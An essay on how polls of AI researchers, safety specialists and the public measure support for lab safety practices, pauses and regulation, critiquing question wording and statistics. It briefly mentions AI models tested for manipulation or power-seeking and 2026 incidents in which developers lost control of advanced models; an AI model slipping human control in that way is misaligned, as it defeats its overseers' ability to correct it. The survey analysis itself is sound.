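Answers are hard to compare when a question lets respondents ask for more without giving anything up. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 72% of AI researchers in a recent survey by the research project AI Impacts favoured more or much more AI safety research. We can't tell from the percentage alone whether they would cut anything to pay for it, or what they would cut.

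A pollster could instead ask, "If total spending stayed the same, which area should grow, and which should shrink to pay for it?" or ask where the next $1 million should go, much as CaML asked about the next dollar. This measures something slightly different from importance. Someone may consider technical research the most important area but think its best projects already have funding, and so give the next million to policy. The pollster should also specify whether "resources" means money, people or attention, because an area with plenty of money may still have too few qualified people.

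### Good, and good enough

Someone who supports a policy may think it would solve the problem, or only that it would be better than nothing. In AIPI's poll, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". AIPI acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. Voters who agreed may not have believed that anyone knows how to build such a switch.

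This matters more in the AI safety community, where some people want audits instead of a pause and others want both. A pollster can separate them with two statements:

- "AI companies should let independent auditors test their most advanced models before release."
- "If companies did this, it would be safe enough to keep building more capable models without a pause."

Someone who supports audits but disagrees that they would be enough for safety may still want a pause. If the poll omitted the statement about safety, a reader could easily count that person as satisfied with audits.

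AIPI itself suggests that the 63% of voters who preferred a ban to no regulation were mostly rejecting no regulation, not calling for a ban. Similarly, the 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation may include voters who wanted a ban, since that question didn't offer one. The 66% who preferred guardrails to a ban are a better measure of support for guardrails over the stricter policy, though some of them may also think that guardrails are not enough.

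Some people also oppose a measure because they think it is too weak and will reduce the pressure for a stronger one. On a Likert scale, they would look the same as people who want no rules at all. A follow-up question asking everyone who disagrees whether the measure goes too far or not far enough would distinguish the two groups.

### Unsure respondents and undefined terms

If a poll has no "not sure" option, unsure people have to guess, skip the question or choose a middle answer that doesn't describe their view. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. China was the most common answer, at 36%, but 33% said they were not sure. Without that option, China's lead might have looked larger or smaller, depending on how those people guessed.

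How a pollster treats unsure respondents also affects the headline figure. In AIPI's poll, 55% of voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, 26% opposed it and 19% were unsure. If a pollster dropped the unsure voters, support would rise to 55/81, or 68%. Either figure is legitimate if the pollster explains it, but a figure that excludes unsure respondents isn't comparable with one that includes them.

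In another question, about AI and jobs, Pew Research Center rotated the options "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" so that neither always came first. It kept "not sure" (14%) separate from "no answer" (1%). Polls of the AI safety community could separate these answers further. An expert who is unsure may not have thought about the question, may think the evidence is inadequate, or may think the answer depends on details the pollster left out. An employee of an AI company may prefer not to say. A pollster who offers "it depends on details not given here" as an option will also find out which questions need rewriting.

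Undefined terms are worse than missing options because respondents may interpret the same question differently without noticing. The 2023 AIMS survey left AI terms undefined to measure how the public understood them. About 34% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, and 24% thought that superintelligence did. Someone in the second group could take a "ban on superintelligence" to mean a ban on products they already use.

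Definitions help, but they don't remove all disagreement. Cybernews defined AGI for its respondents as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Even so, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, as Playtech reports, while 3.9% thought it impossible. Much of that disagreement may be about what current systems can do, and a poll ought to detect disagreement of that kind.

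### Wording experiments on AI researchers

The best wording experiments on experts come from AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in *FAQ* that the team first asks test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. In the real survey, the team randomly assigns researchers different versions of some questions. The groups that receive each version should therefore have similar opinions, so a large difference in their answers suggests that the wording caused it.

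The most striking difference is between two questions about full automation. One asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. We would therefore expect the date for all tasks to be no earlier than the date for all occupations.

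The researchers' answers went the other way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that forecasts in the 2023 survey reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The gap persists in the latest edition, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the new dates are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

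Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they note two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have made full automation seem more distant.

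A simpler experiment changed only the form of the answer. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that could do every task, the group that named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

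Other questions were less sensitive to wording. Grace reports that three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, one of them limited to the next hundred years, all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. An open question can make the same concern look rare. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since a person may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation day to day.

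When different versions of a question give different results, the pollster has to decide which figure to publish. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a headline date of 2059 and noted that it left out the question about occupations, which had produced much later dates in 2016. A later post, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining both questions into a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. AIPI's result could be reported similarly, as 21% to 63% support for a ban, depending on the alternative offered.

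A summary also has to preserve what respondents estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about its panel of AI experts, originally presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers criticised this, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

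Comparisons over time have the same problem. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. Portfolio gives 34% for a faster pace, 29% for the current one and 34% for a slower one. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% supported slowing, but comparing the two results can't show whether opinion shifted, because Cybernews asked what should happen, not what would make respondents optimistic, and polled a different sample.

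Most polls of the AI safety community are too small to repeat these experiments. If 100 people answer and half get each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided (1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50)). With GovAI's 51 respondents, it would be about 27 points. Polls of either size could fail to detect an effect as large as the 19-point change in AIPI's data-centre questions.

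A small poll can instead give everyone both versions of a question, far apart in the questionnaire and in random order, and count the people whose answers conflict. Some respondents will notice the repetition and make their answers match, so the count will probably be too low. The poll can also easily copy the exact wording of an earlier one, so that a difference in wording can't explain a difference in results.

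## What respondents want AI companies to do

In 2023 GovAI asked 51 specialists about 50 measures AI companies might take to reduce risk, and most respondents supported nearly all of them. Researchers have since asked about similar measures with different wording, or asked a wider range of people, and found smaller majorities.

### The GovAI survey

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Each statement named something that "AGI labs should" do, and respondents rated it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know", and these answers count in the percentages but not in the means. On outside audits, for example, 43 people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed, so the mean was (43 × 2 + 7 × 1 − 1)/51 = 1.80.

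The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39. On the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that companies should:

- assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it;
- test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people or seek power;
- commission audits, in which outsiders examine the model before deployment;
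- hire external red teams, who attack the model on purpose to find its weaknesses;
- restrict who can use the model, how they can use it, or whether it can reach the internet;
- monitor how people use the model after deployment and how it affects society;
- review their own research for possible harms before publishing it.

Respondents disagreed most (16.2%) with the statement that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any that already exist. The second-highest disagreement (15.4%) was with letting researchers from rival companies scrutinise a model before deployment. Both statements were optional. Six people disagreed with each, and more than half of those who answered agreed. Seven people disagreed that companies should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open-sourcing them is safe, but the percentage was lower (13.7%) because all 51 respondents rated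 that statement.

Only one statement, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, did not get majority support. Of 38 people, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, and 17 were neutral or didn't know.

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who rated all 50 and 22 seconds for someone who rated only the 30 compulsory ones. That is enough time for people who know the field to give an informed reaction, but not to work out how a policy would operate.

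### Company staff compared with other experts

Schuett and colleagues report that staff of AI companies, whose employers would have to change their behaviour, agreed more strongly with the practices (a mean of 1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). They found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

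However, the published figures don't support this. The survey's appendix gives each sector's mean for each statement, and those means average about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. Averaging over all ratings instead would give the optional statements less weight, because fewer people answered them. Academics rated those statements lower than the compulsory ones, so their average would rise a little, further from 1.16.

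The significance test has problems too. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. This count, called U, can't exceed the number of pairs. With 25 company staff and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, yet the reported U is 325,295. The test must have compared individual ratings instead of people, so someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" could count up to 50 times. This makes a chance difference between two small groups look far more certain than it is.

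The reported U statistic for the comparison between company staff and civil society is 1,106,715. U cannot exceed the number of pairs of ratings, and even if all 25 staff and all 13 civil-society respondents had rated every statement, their 1,250 and 650 ratings would form only 812,500 pairs. At least one published number must be wrong, so it is safer not to claim that company staff were more supportive until somebody reruns the analysis.

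The differences on particular statements may be more informative, though none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Company staff were less supportive than the other experts of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91), notifying a government before deployment (0.55 against 1.23) and registering large training runs with a government (0.87 against 1.32). They were much more willing to let rival researchers scrutinise their models (1.22 against 0.25). They supported reporting accidents to governments and other companies about as strongly as the other experts did (1.71 against 1.68), so any reluctance to deal with officials may be about involving them before a launch rather than distrust of government in general.

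### Why agreement was so high

The agreement is partly explained by where the statements came from. Schuett and colleagues took them from what companies already did or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already used red teams and were working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had said it planned to commission outside audits. A company employee who agreed with these statements was often just approving of existing policy.

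But respondents also supported practices that no company was publicly known to follow. The mean score was 1.39 for a board risk committee, 1.38 for a chief risk officer and 1.29 for an internal audit team that reports to the board. These scores are lower than those for red teaming (1.76) or capability tests (1.88), so familiarity may have increased support, but it can't account for most of it.

Vague wording probably mattered more. One statement was that "a significant fraction" of employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. Forty-nine people agreed and nobody disagreed, but some may have wanted a tenth of staff on safety and others half. Another statement was in favor of "appropriate" safety restrictions, which almost anyone could support because people can judge for themselves what is appropriate.

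Support fell when the statements became more specific. While 98% wanted restrictions on powerful models, 76.5% agreed that companies should strongly consider offering them only through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model without receiving a copy of it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug", because others can develop the details once the general idea has support. That is reasonable for a first survey, but a legislator can't cite the 98% as support for any particular audit law.

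None of the statements mentioned trade-offs. An expert might support audits that delay a release by a week but not by six months. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from the list, respondents suggested another 50 practices, some of which dealt with trade-offs. One was for companies to set up their governance so that they can give up profit for the benefit of society, and another was for them to protect themselves from lawsuits for doing so. Two people wanted "merge and assist" clauses, in which a company promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead.

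### Enforcement and competitors

Someone who agrees that companies should commission audits may want a law that requires audits, an industry standard, or only a good example from the market leader. Schuett and colleagues describe a path in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies adopt them, and governments write them into law. They intended the survey mainly to help best practices emerge, so they did not ask whether a practice should be compulsory.

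They did discuss enforcement at their online workshop on 5 May 2023, which 21 of the invited experts attended. Participants saw several obstacles to spreading good practice:

- A company might accept lower profits for more safety only if its competitors did the same.
- It might race because it expects a less responsible company to get there first.
- Cooperation between companies might break competition law.
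- A company that documents a risk gives its opponents evidence for a lawsuit.

Participants suggested that a third party could check whether companies follow best practices, and some wanted binding regulation. We don't know how many of the 51 respondents would have agreed.

These obstacles later affected one of the practices the experts endorsed. In the survey, 92% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI's survey statement had no such condition, so a respondent who shared Anthropic's new position could have agreed or disagreed with it, depending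 on which competitors they had in mind.

Anthropic delayed a training run that November even without the pledge. A company can evidently follow a practice it hasn't promised to follow, but outsiders then can't predict whether it will do so again.

An international agreement could in principle let companies pause without falling behind their competitors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted such an agreement was feasible.

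A national law would at least bind all companies in one country. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists risk assessments, security measures and outside scrutiny among the things a law could require of AI developers, and all three were on GovAI's list. By November 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), governance was moving beyond statements of principle to detailed rules. Experts support or oppose a rule partly because of what they expect from the regulator, and later researchers tried to control for this.

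### Later surveys of experts

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to GovAI's survey. Three of its six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and one had also worked on GovAI's survey. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 answered. About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety. The others worked on critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

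Uuk and colleagues asked respondents whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. They told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. These assumptions rule out concerns about enforcement and most concerns about competitors. An expert who thinks audits work in principle but no government could supervise them would have to give a favourable answer.

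Even so, agreement was lower than in GovAI's survey:

| Measure | GovAI, 2023: companies should do this | Uuk and colleagues, 2024: this would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before deployment | 98% | 62–87% |
| Reporting of safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% |
| Halt when a model is too dangerous | 92% | 51–78% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks. The measures differ somewhat between the surveys. For instance, a third party sets the threshold in the 2024 version of the halt. The gap doesn't show that experts changed their minds, because it is easier to agree that a company should do something than that doing it would reduce, say, discrimination. The respondents also differed. Only six of the 76 worked in industry, while 25 of GovAI's 51 were company staff.

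Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents for their reasons, which GovAI had not done. Several experts thought that the quality of a risk assessment depends on the independence of whoever carries it out, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to find it safe. Others warned that auditors lack standard methods, an objection similar to the one Westover and Sheffield raised in 2026 to Amodei's audits. At least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but a feasible measure can still cost more than a company is willing to pay.

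Respondents also had to pick the ten most effective measures, and nearly two-thirds included outside audits. This result is more useful than the ratings for setting priorities, because everybody had to leave out 17 measures. It suggests that audits were rated highly in 2023 not just because that survey let people agree with everything.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The experts ranked risks rather than policies, but they also judged who was responsible for addressing those risks. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

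The experts in this study thought precautions would help but not be enough. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures were taken. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks still exceeded 10%, among them dangerous AI capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since losses of more than $100 billion counted even if nobody died.

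### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers in general are less united than GovAI's specialists, at least on publishing research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. In that survey, 59% supported a review of possible harms before publication, compared with the 98% who backed a similar statement in GovAI's survey. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to support such reviews. This suggests that GovAI's choice of specialists explains some of the gap, although the different wording and the four years between the surveys may also contribute.

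In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. In Field's later survey, only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Neither result shows how much progress the respondents would give up for safety.

On one issue, lethal autonomous weapons, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed the work what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. People don't always do what they predict, but their answers separate strong objections from mild ones better than a rating scale does. A poll of company safety staff could ask what they would do if their employer skipped an audit.

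The 2019 survey also gives some idea of whom researchers would accept as an enforcer. Researchers rated their trust in various bodies to shape AI in the public interest on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. In a 2018 survey with a similar question, the American public trusted the military (1.56) more than the United Nations (1.06), so a regulator that suits researchers might not suit voters.

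The most recent comparison with the public, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), uses a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, but two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. As in GovAI's survey, the statement didn't say whether this responsibility should be legal or moral.

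O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academic researchers and 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Only 37% of the British public chose this option in an earlier poll, but a quarter of respondents to that poll answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding the "don't know" answers, the figures are about 49% for the public, 49% for academics and 45% for industry researchers, so the gap mostly disappears.

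AI researchers may disagree with the safety specialists about open models. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed wanted advanced AI models to be open source, while 84% of GovAI's respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models unless the company could show that doing so was sufficiently safe. Someone could hold both views if they thought companies can usually show this. To find out whether the groups disagree, a pollster could ask both if a company should openly release a model that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

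## What respondents say about pausing, slowing or banning AI development

In GovAI's survey, 92% of the specialists agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. GovAI didn't ask whether development was already too fast. In August 2025, a forum user asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong roughly that question. The user had seen people at each extreme of the debate claim that these communities were at the other extreme. Only 39 people voted on the EA Forum and about 30 on LessWrong.

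### One mark on a 21-point scale

On the EA Forum, the organiser listed 21 policies in order. Point 1 was to subsidise superintelligence everywhere without regulating it, point 7 was to neither subsidise nor regulate AI, and point 21 was never to build AGI. Each voter marked one place on the scale. The organiser later grouped the marks and published percentages, from which the vote counts follow:

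| Position | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 8 | 21% |
| Other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| No regulation and no subsidy | 2 | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US lab | 2 | 5% |

Fifteen of the 39 voters (38%) wanted a pause now or no AGI ever. Even if they had been a random sample of effective altruists, the true share could have been quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the result:

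(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 15/39, *n* = 39 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 25% to 54%. Adding the eight people who wanted a pause after some event raises the share to 59%, with an interval of 43% to 73%, so we can't be sure that a majority supported any kind of pause. We can be more confident that a majority supported at least some restriction, which received 35 of 39 votes (90%), with an interval of 76% to 96%.

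These voters were self-selected, and the formula can't correct for that. The organiser warned that they were a tiny subset of effective altruists and that the sample could be badly biased. The organiser concluded only that there was more evidence that effective altruists want AI paused or stopped than that they want it accelerated.

The scale can hide support for a pause. The organiser doubted that any single order would make sense to everyone, and told voters they might need to average their positions. Suppose a voter wants both responsible scaling policies (companies' promises to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable), at point 8, and an immediate global pause, at point 18. The average is point 13, a ban on AI agents, which she may not want at all. If she marks it anyway, her vote counts as support for other regulation instead of a pause.

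### Separate votes on each policy

LessWrong had no built-in poll, so the organiser posted each policy there as a separate comment and asked readers to vote on whether they agreed. After three days, the organiser described the response in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*. Here are the policies that the description covers, with their places on the EA Forum scale:

| Point | Policy | Response on LessWrong |
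|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pause if AI greatly speeds up AI progress, for example tenfold | Strong support |
| 13 | Ban AI agents | Near zero |
| 14 | Pause if AI causes a major disaster | Strong support |
| 16 | Make AI progress very slow through heavy regulation | Strong support |
| 17 | Pause if there is mass unemployment | Near zero |
| 18 | Pause now, if the pause is global | Strongest support |
| 19 | Pause now in one country | Near zero |
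| 20 | Shut AI down for decades | Moderate support |
| 21 | Never build AGI | Strong opposition |

Support for these policies rises and falls as they get stricter. If everyone who supported a strict policy also supported the milder ones, it would fall steadily. A pause over mass unemployment had almost no support, although its two neighbours on the scale were among the most popular policies. The voters apparently cared about the reason for a pause and about who would take part, which a single mark on a scale doesn't record.

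LessWrong shows agreement votes minus disagreement votes, so a policy with 15 votes for and 15 against gets the same score as one with no votes. The near-zero score for a pause by one country may mean that voters were evenly split or that most of them were indifferent.

In the EA Forum poll, 13% of voters chose a permanent stop, while LessWrong respondents strongly opposed one. These results are compatible because the other 34 of the 39 EA Forum voters preferred something milder, and many of them would presumably have voted against "never build AGI" if they had seen it on its own.

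The format has the opposite effect for a global pause. The organiser thought that people on LessWrong were agreeing with policies they considered good even if not sufficient. If four of ten voters like a global pause best, and the other six prefer strict regulation but would welcome a pause if the world could arrange one, support for a pause would be 40% on the scale and 100% in separate votes. The forums also have different readers, so we can't attribute every difference to the format.

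Neither poll included a permanent ban on superintelligence alone. The list distinguished AGI from superintelligence only in its policies for acceleration. A voter could oppose "never build AGI" because she hopes AGI will cure diseases, and still support the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed a year later, at least if it allowed AGI.

The organiser also asked what individuals may do themselves. Of the 27 who answered on the EA Forum, roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role, and about half of those accepted work that makes models more capable. Voters on LessWrong accepted safety jobs, even at less safe labs, and paying for AI, but not investing in AI companies. The organiser noted that the personal question was about what is permissible, while the policy question was about what would be best. The personal answers can therefore look more lenient than the policy views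 without contradicting them, since someone who wants a global pause can take a safety job until there is one.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

The largest survey of the AI safety community on this question is from 2024, when AE Studio, which works on neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." For a random sample of that size, the confidence interval around 60% would be 51% to 68%. But AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the survey shares much of the selection bias of the 2025 polls and isn't independent confirmation of their results.

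The statement also combines two policies, a full pause and a dramatic slowing. When a reader pointed this out, Cameron Berg of AE Studio conceded that the question was too vague to distinguish between them. He and his colleagues had wanted to know whether researchers considered the current pace of progress acceptable. The wording suits that purpose, but a campaigner who cites the result as 60% support for a pause overstates it.

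These researchers generally didn't expect AGI within five years, so for most of them, the reason for wanting a slowdown can't have been that AGI was about to arrive. AE Studio links their views on a slowdown to its finding that they generally doubted alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. That finding suits AE Studio, which promotes neglected approaches, but it published the anonymised answers and a tool for analysing them, so sceptics can check.

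Although these researchers supported a slowdown, they generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI capabilities. AE Studio attributes this to a belief that capabilities are already advancing so fast that alignment research would add little. The survey didn't test this explanation, and the researchers may instead value the alignment research more than they fear its effect on capabilities.

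AE Studio also trained a classifier to predict each researcher's answer from personality and moral attitudes. The most useful predictor of views on a pause was how much someone valued liberty, which on this questionnaire includes resistance to government control. The ranking of predictors doesn't show whether people who valued liberty more were more or less likely to support a pause. But it does suggest a gap in the survey statement, which didn't specify who would do the pausing. Someone who dislikes government control might want companies to slow down voluntarily but oppose a law forcing them to.

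### AI researchers in general

Researchers outside the safety community are more divided about the pace of AI. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters in October 2023 for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They recruited the experts by emailing 8,000 people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 1.5% took part, despite the offer of a $50 gift card for about ten minutes' work.

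Respondents had to choose one of four responses to the risks of advanced AI: accelerate progress, maintain the current rate, slow it down, or take an "indefinite pause". The voters were more likely than the experts to choose slowing down or pausing. The options did not include a temporary pause, so someone who agreed with the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months, had to decide whether that was closer to slowing down or to pausing indefinitely.

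Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked who should manage the risks. More than half of the experts chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, while about 15% chose the companies.

A much larger survey included a similar question. Tech Brew (2025) reports, apparently from an early release of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, that four in ten researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. Someone who is happy with today's pace could also oppose the fastest possible one, which may be why the share opposed is a little higher than the 34% of AI Impacts' respondents who preferred slower progress in December 2024.

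The Cybernews poll is the only one of these polls taken after the incidents of summer 2026. It ran from 1 to 9 October and surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* and Playtech both report the same main results. For the most advanced systems, 39.2% of respondents wanted slower development, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted the current pace.

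These percentages are consistent with 102 answers: 40 people favoured slowing, 16 favoured a temporary pause, 26 favoured the current pace, and 20 said something else. In total, 56 people (55%) favoured slowing or pausing, which is probably why a news report said that more than half of the researchers favoured "slowing or stopping". If so, "stopping" meant a temporary pause. For a random sample, the confidence interval would be 45% to 64%, so even this combined majority is uncertain.

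Of the 56 respondents who wanted to slow down or pause, at least 35 did not name misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, since only 21 people in the whole survey (20.4%) did. More respondents named misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (37.9%), or structural effects, such as the concentration of power (28.2%). Someone with those worries might stop supporting a slowdown once security rules or competition law were in place.

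Cybernews's sample also differs from the safety community. Its respondents work on everything from alignment to planning and autonomous systems, and only 21.4% of them were from North America, where most of the leading AI companies are. No poll of the safety community taken since the summer's incidents appears to have been published, so we don't know whether the incidents changed its views.

The general public may be at least as cautious as these researchers. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, reported in IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries chose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing to work on more powerful models for the sake of large benefits. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue. Someone could want a pause for safety without agreeing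 that AI is already good enough, as the first option stated.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

If a careful company stops alone, less careful rivals take the lead. Many people at AI companies conclude that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, the careful company should stay ahead. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build it first is the same argument applied to countries.

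But this argument only counts against stopping alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026, executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one has taken in the stakes. The LessWrong voters had made the same distinction a year earlier, when a global pause was their favourite policy and a pause by one country had no net support.

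Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies are making excuses. He told Reuters that they overestimate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop development unilaterally. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports these comments and his estimate that the chance of human extinction is about 50%.

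This dispute depends partly on how much the careful company's caution would reduce the risk. If it knows how to build superintelligence safely and its rivals don't, its lead could prevent a catastrophe. If nobody knows how, its lead mostly affects when superintelligence is built, and by competing it gives the others a reason to hurry. The size of the lead also matters, because a company can stop for six months and stay in front if it is a year ahead but not if it is a month ahead.

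That autumn, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with Irving and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, but said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, with too many from safety teams. The interviews are therefore useful for learning people's reasons but can't be used to estimate how many others share them.

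Some national security practitioners also seem to doubt that the AI race is worth its risks. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 61% of practitioners put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The most natural reading of IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* is that these respondents already considered the race more dangerous than they could accept. The survey closed before that year's cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models.

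The public is also split on whether to accept falling behind in AI. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in the Politico poll, majorities in several countries would accept their country falling behind if that meant a more responsible approach. But nearly half of 2024 Trump voters thought the United States shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. These Trump voters still preferred a pause to continued development, by 44% to 40%. Some of them may have imagined a pause that America's rivals would join.

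### Enforcement and timing

A global pause would require governments that distrust each other to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. One LessWrong reader commented that "never build AGI" would, alas, require coordination with China as well. That looked no easier a year later, when American companies began to call for slower development and China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* covered the dispute in September 2026). A government has little reason to join a pause if it suspects the aim is to preserve its rival's lead.

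This is a serious objection to a pause next month but a weaker reason never to seek one, because governments can negotiate inspections before they agree to stop anything. The poll questions don't separate these two cases. A voter who thinks a global pause would be good but will never happen can honestly agree with "pause now if it is done globally", and so can a voter who expects a treaty within a year.

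Other critics object to the timing. One EA Forum voter, who wanted no regulation or subsidies for the time being, thought that existing AI was no more dangerous overall than technologies like smartphones. Once AI agents became much better, he would support holding people liable for the harm AI does and giving AI systems economic rights, such as the right to own property. He worried that restrictions on development would go too far. He wrote this in 2025, before the incidents of the following summer, but his reasoning applies however safe AI is in a given year. If a pause has serious drawbacks and can't last forever, it makes sense to save it for when it would help most.

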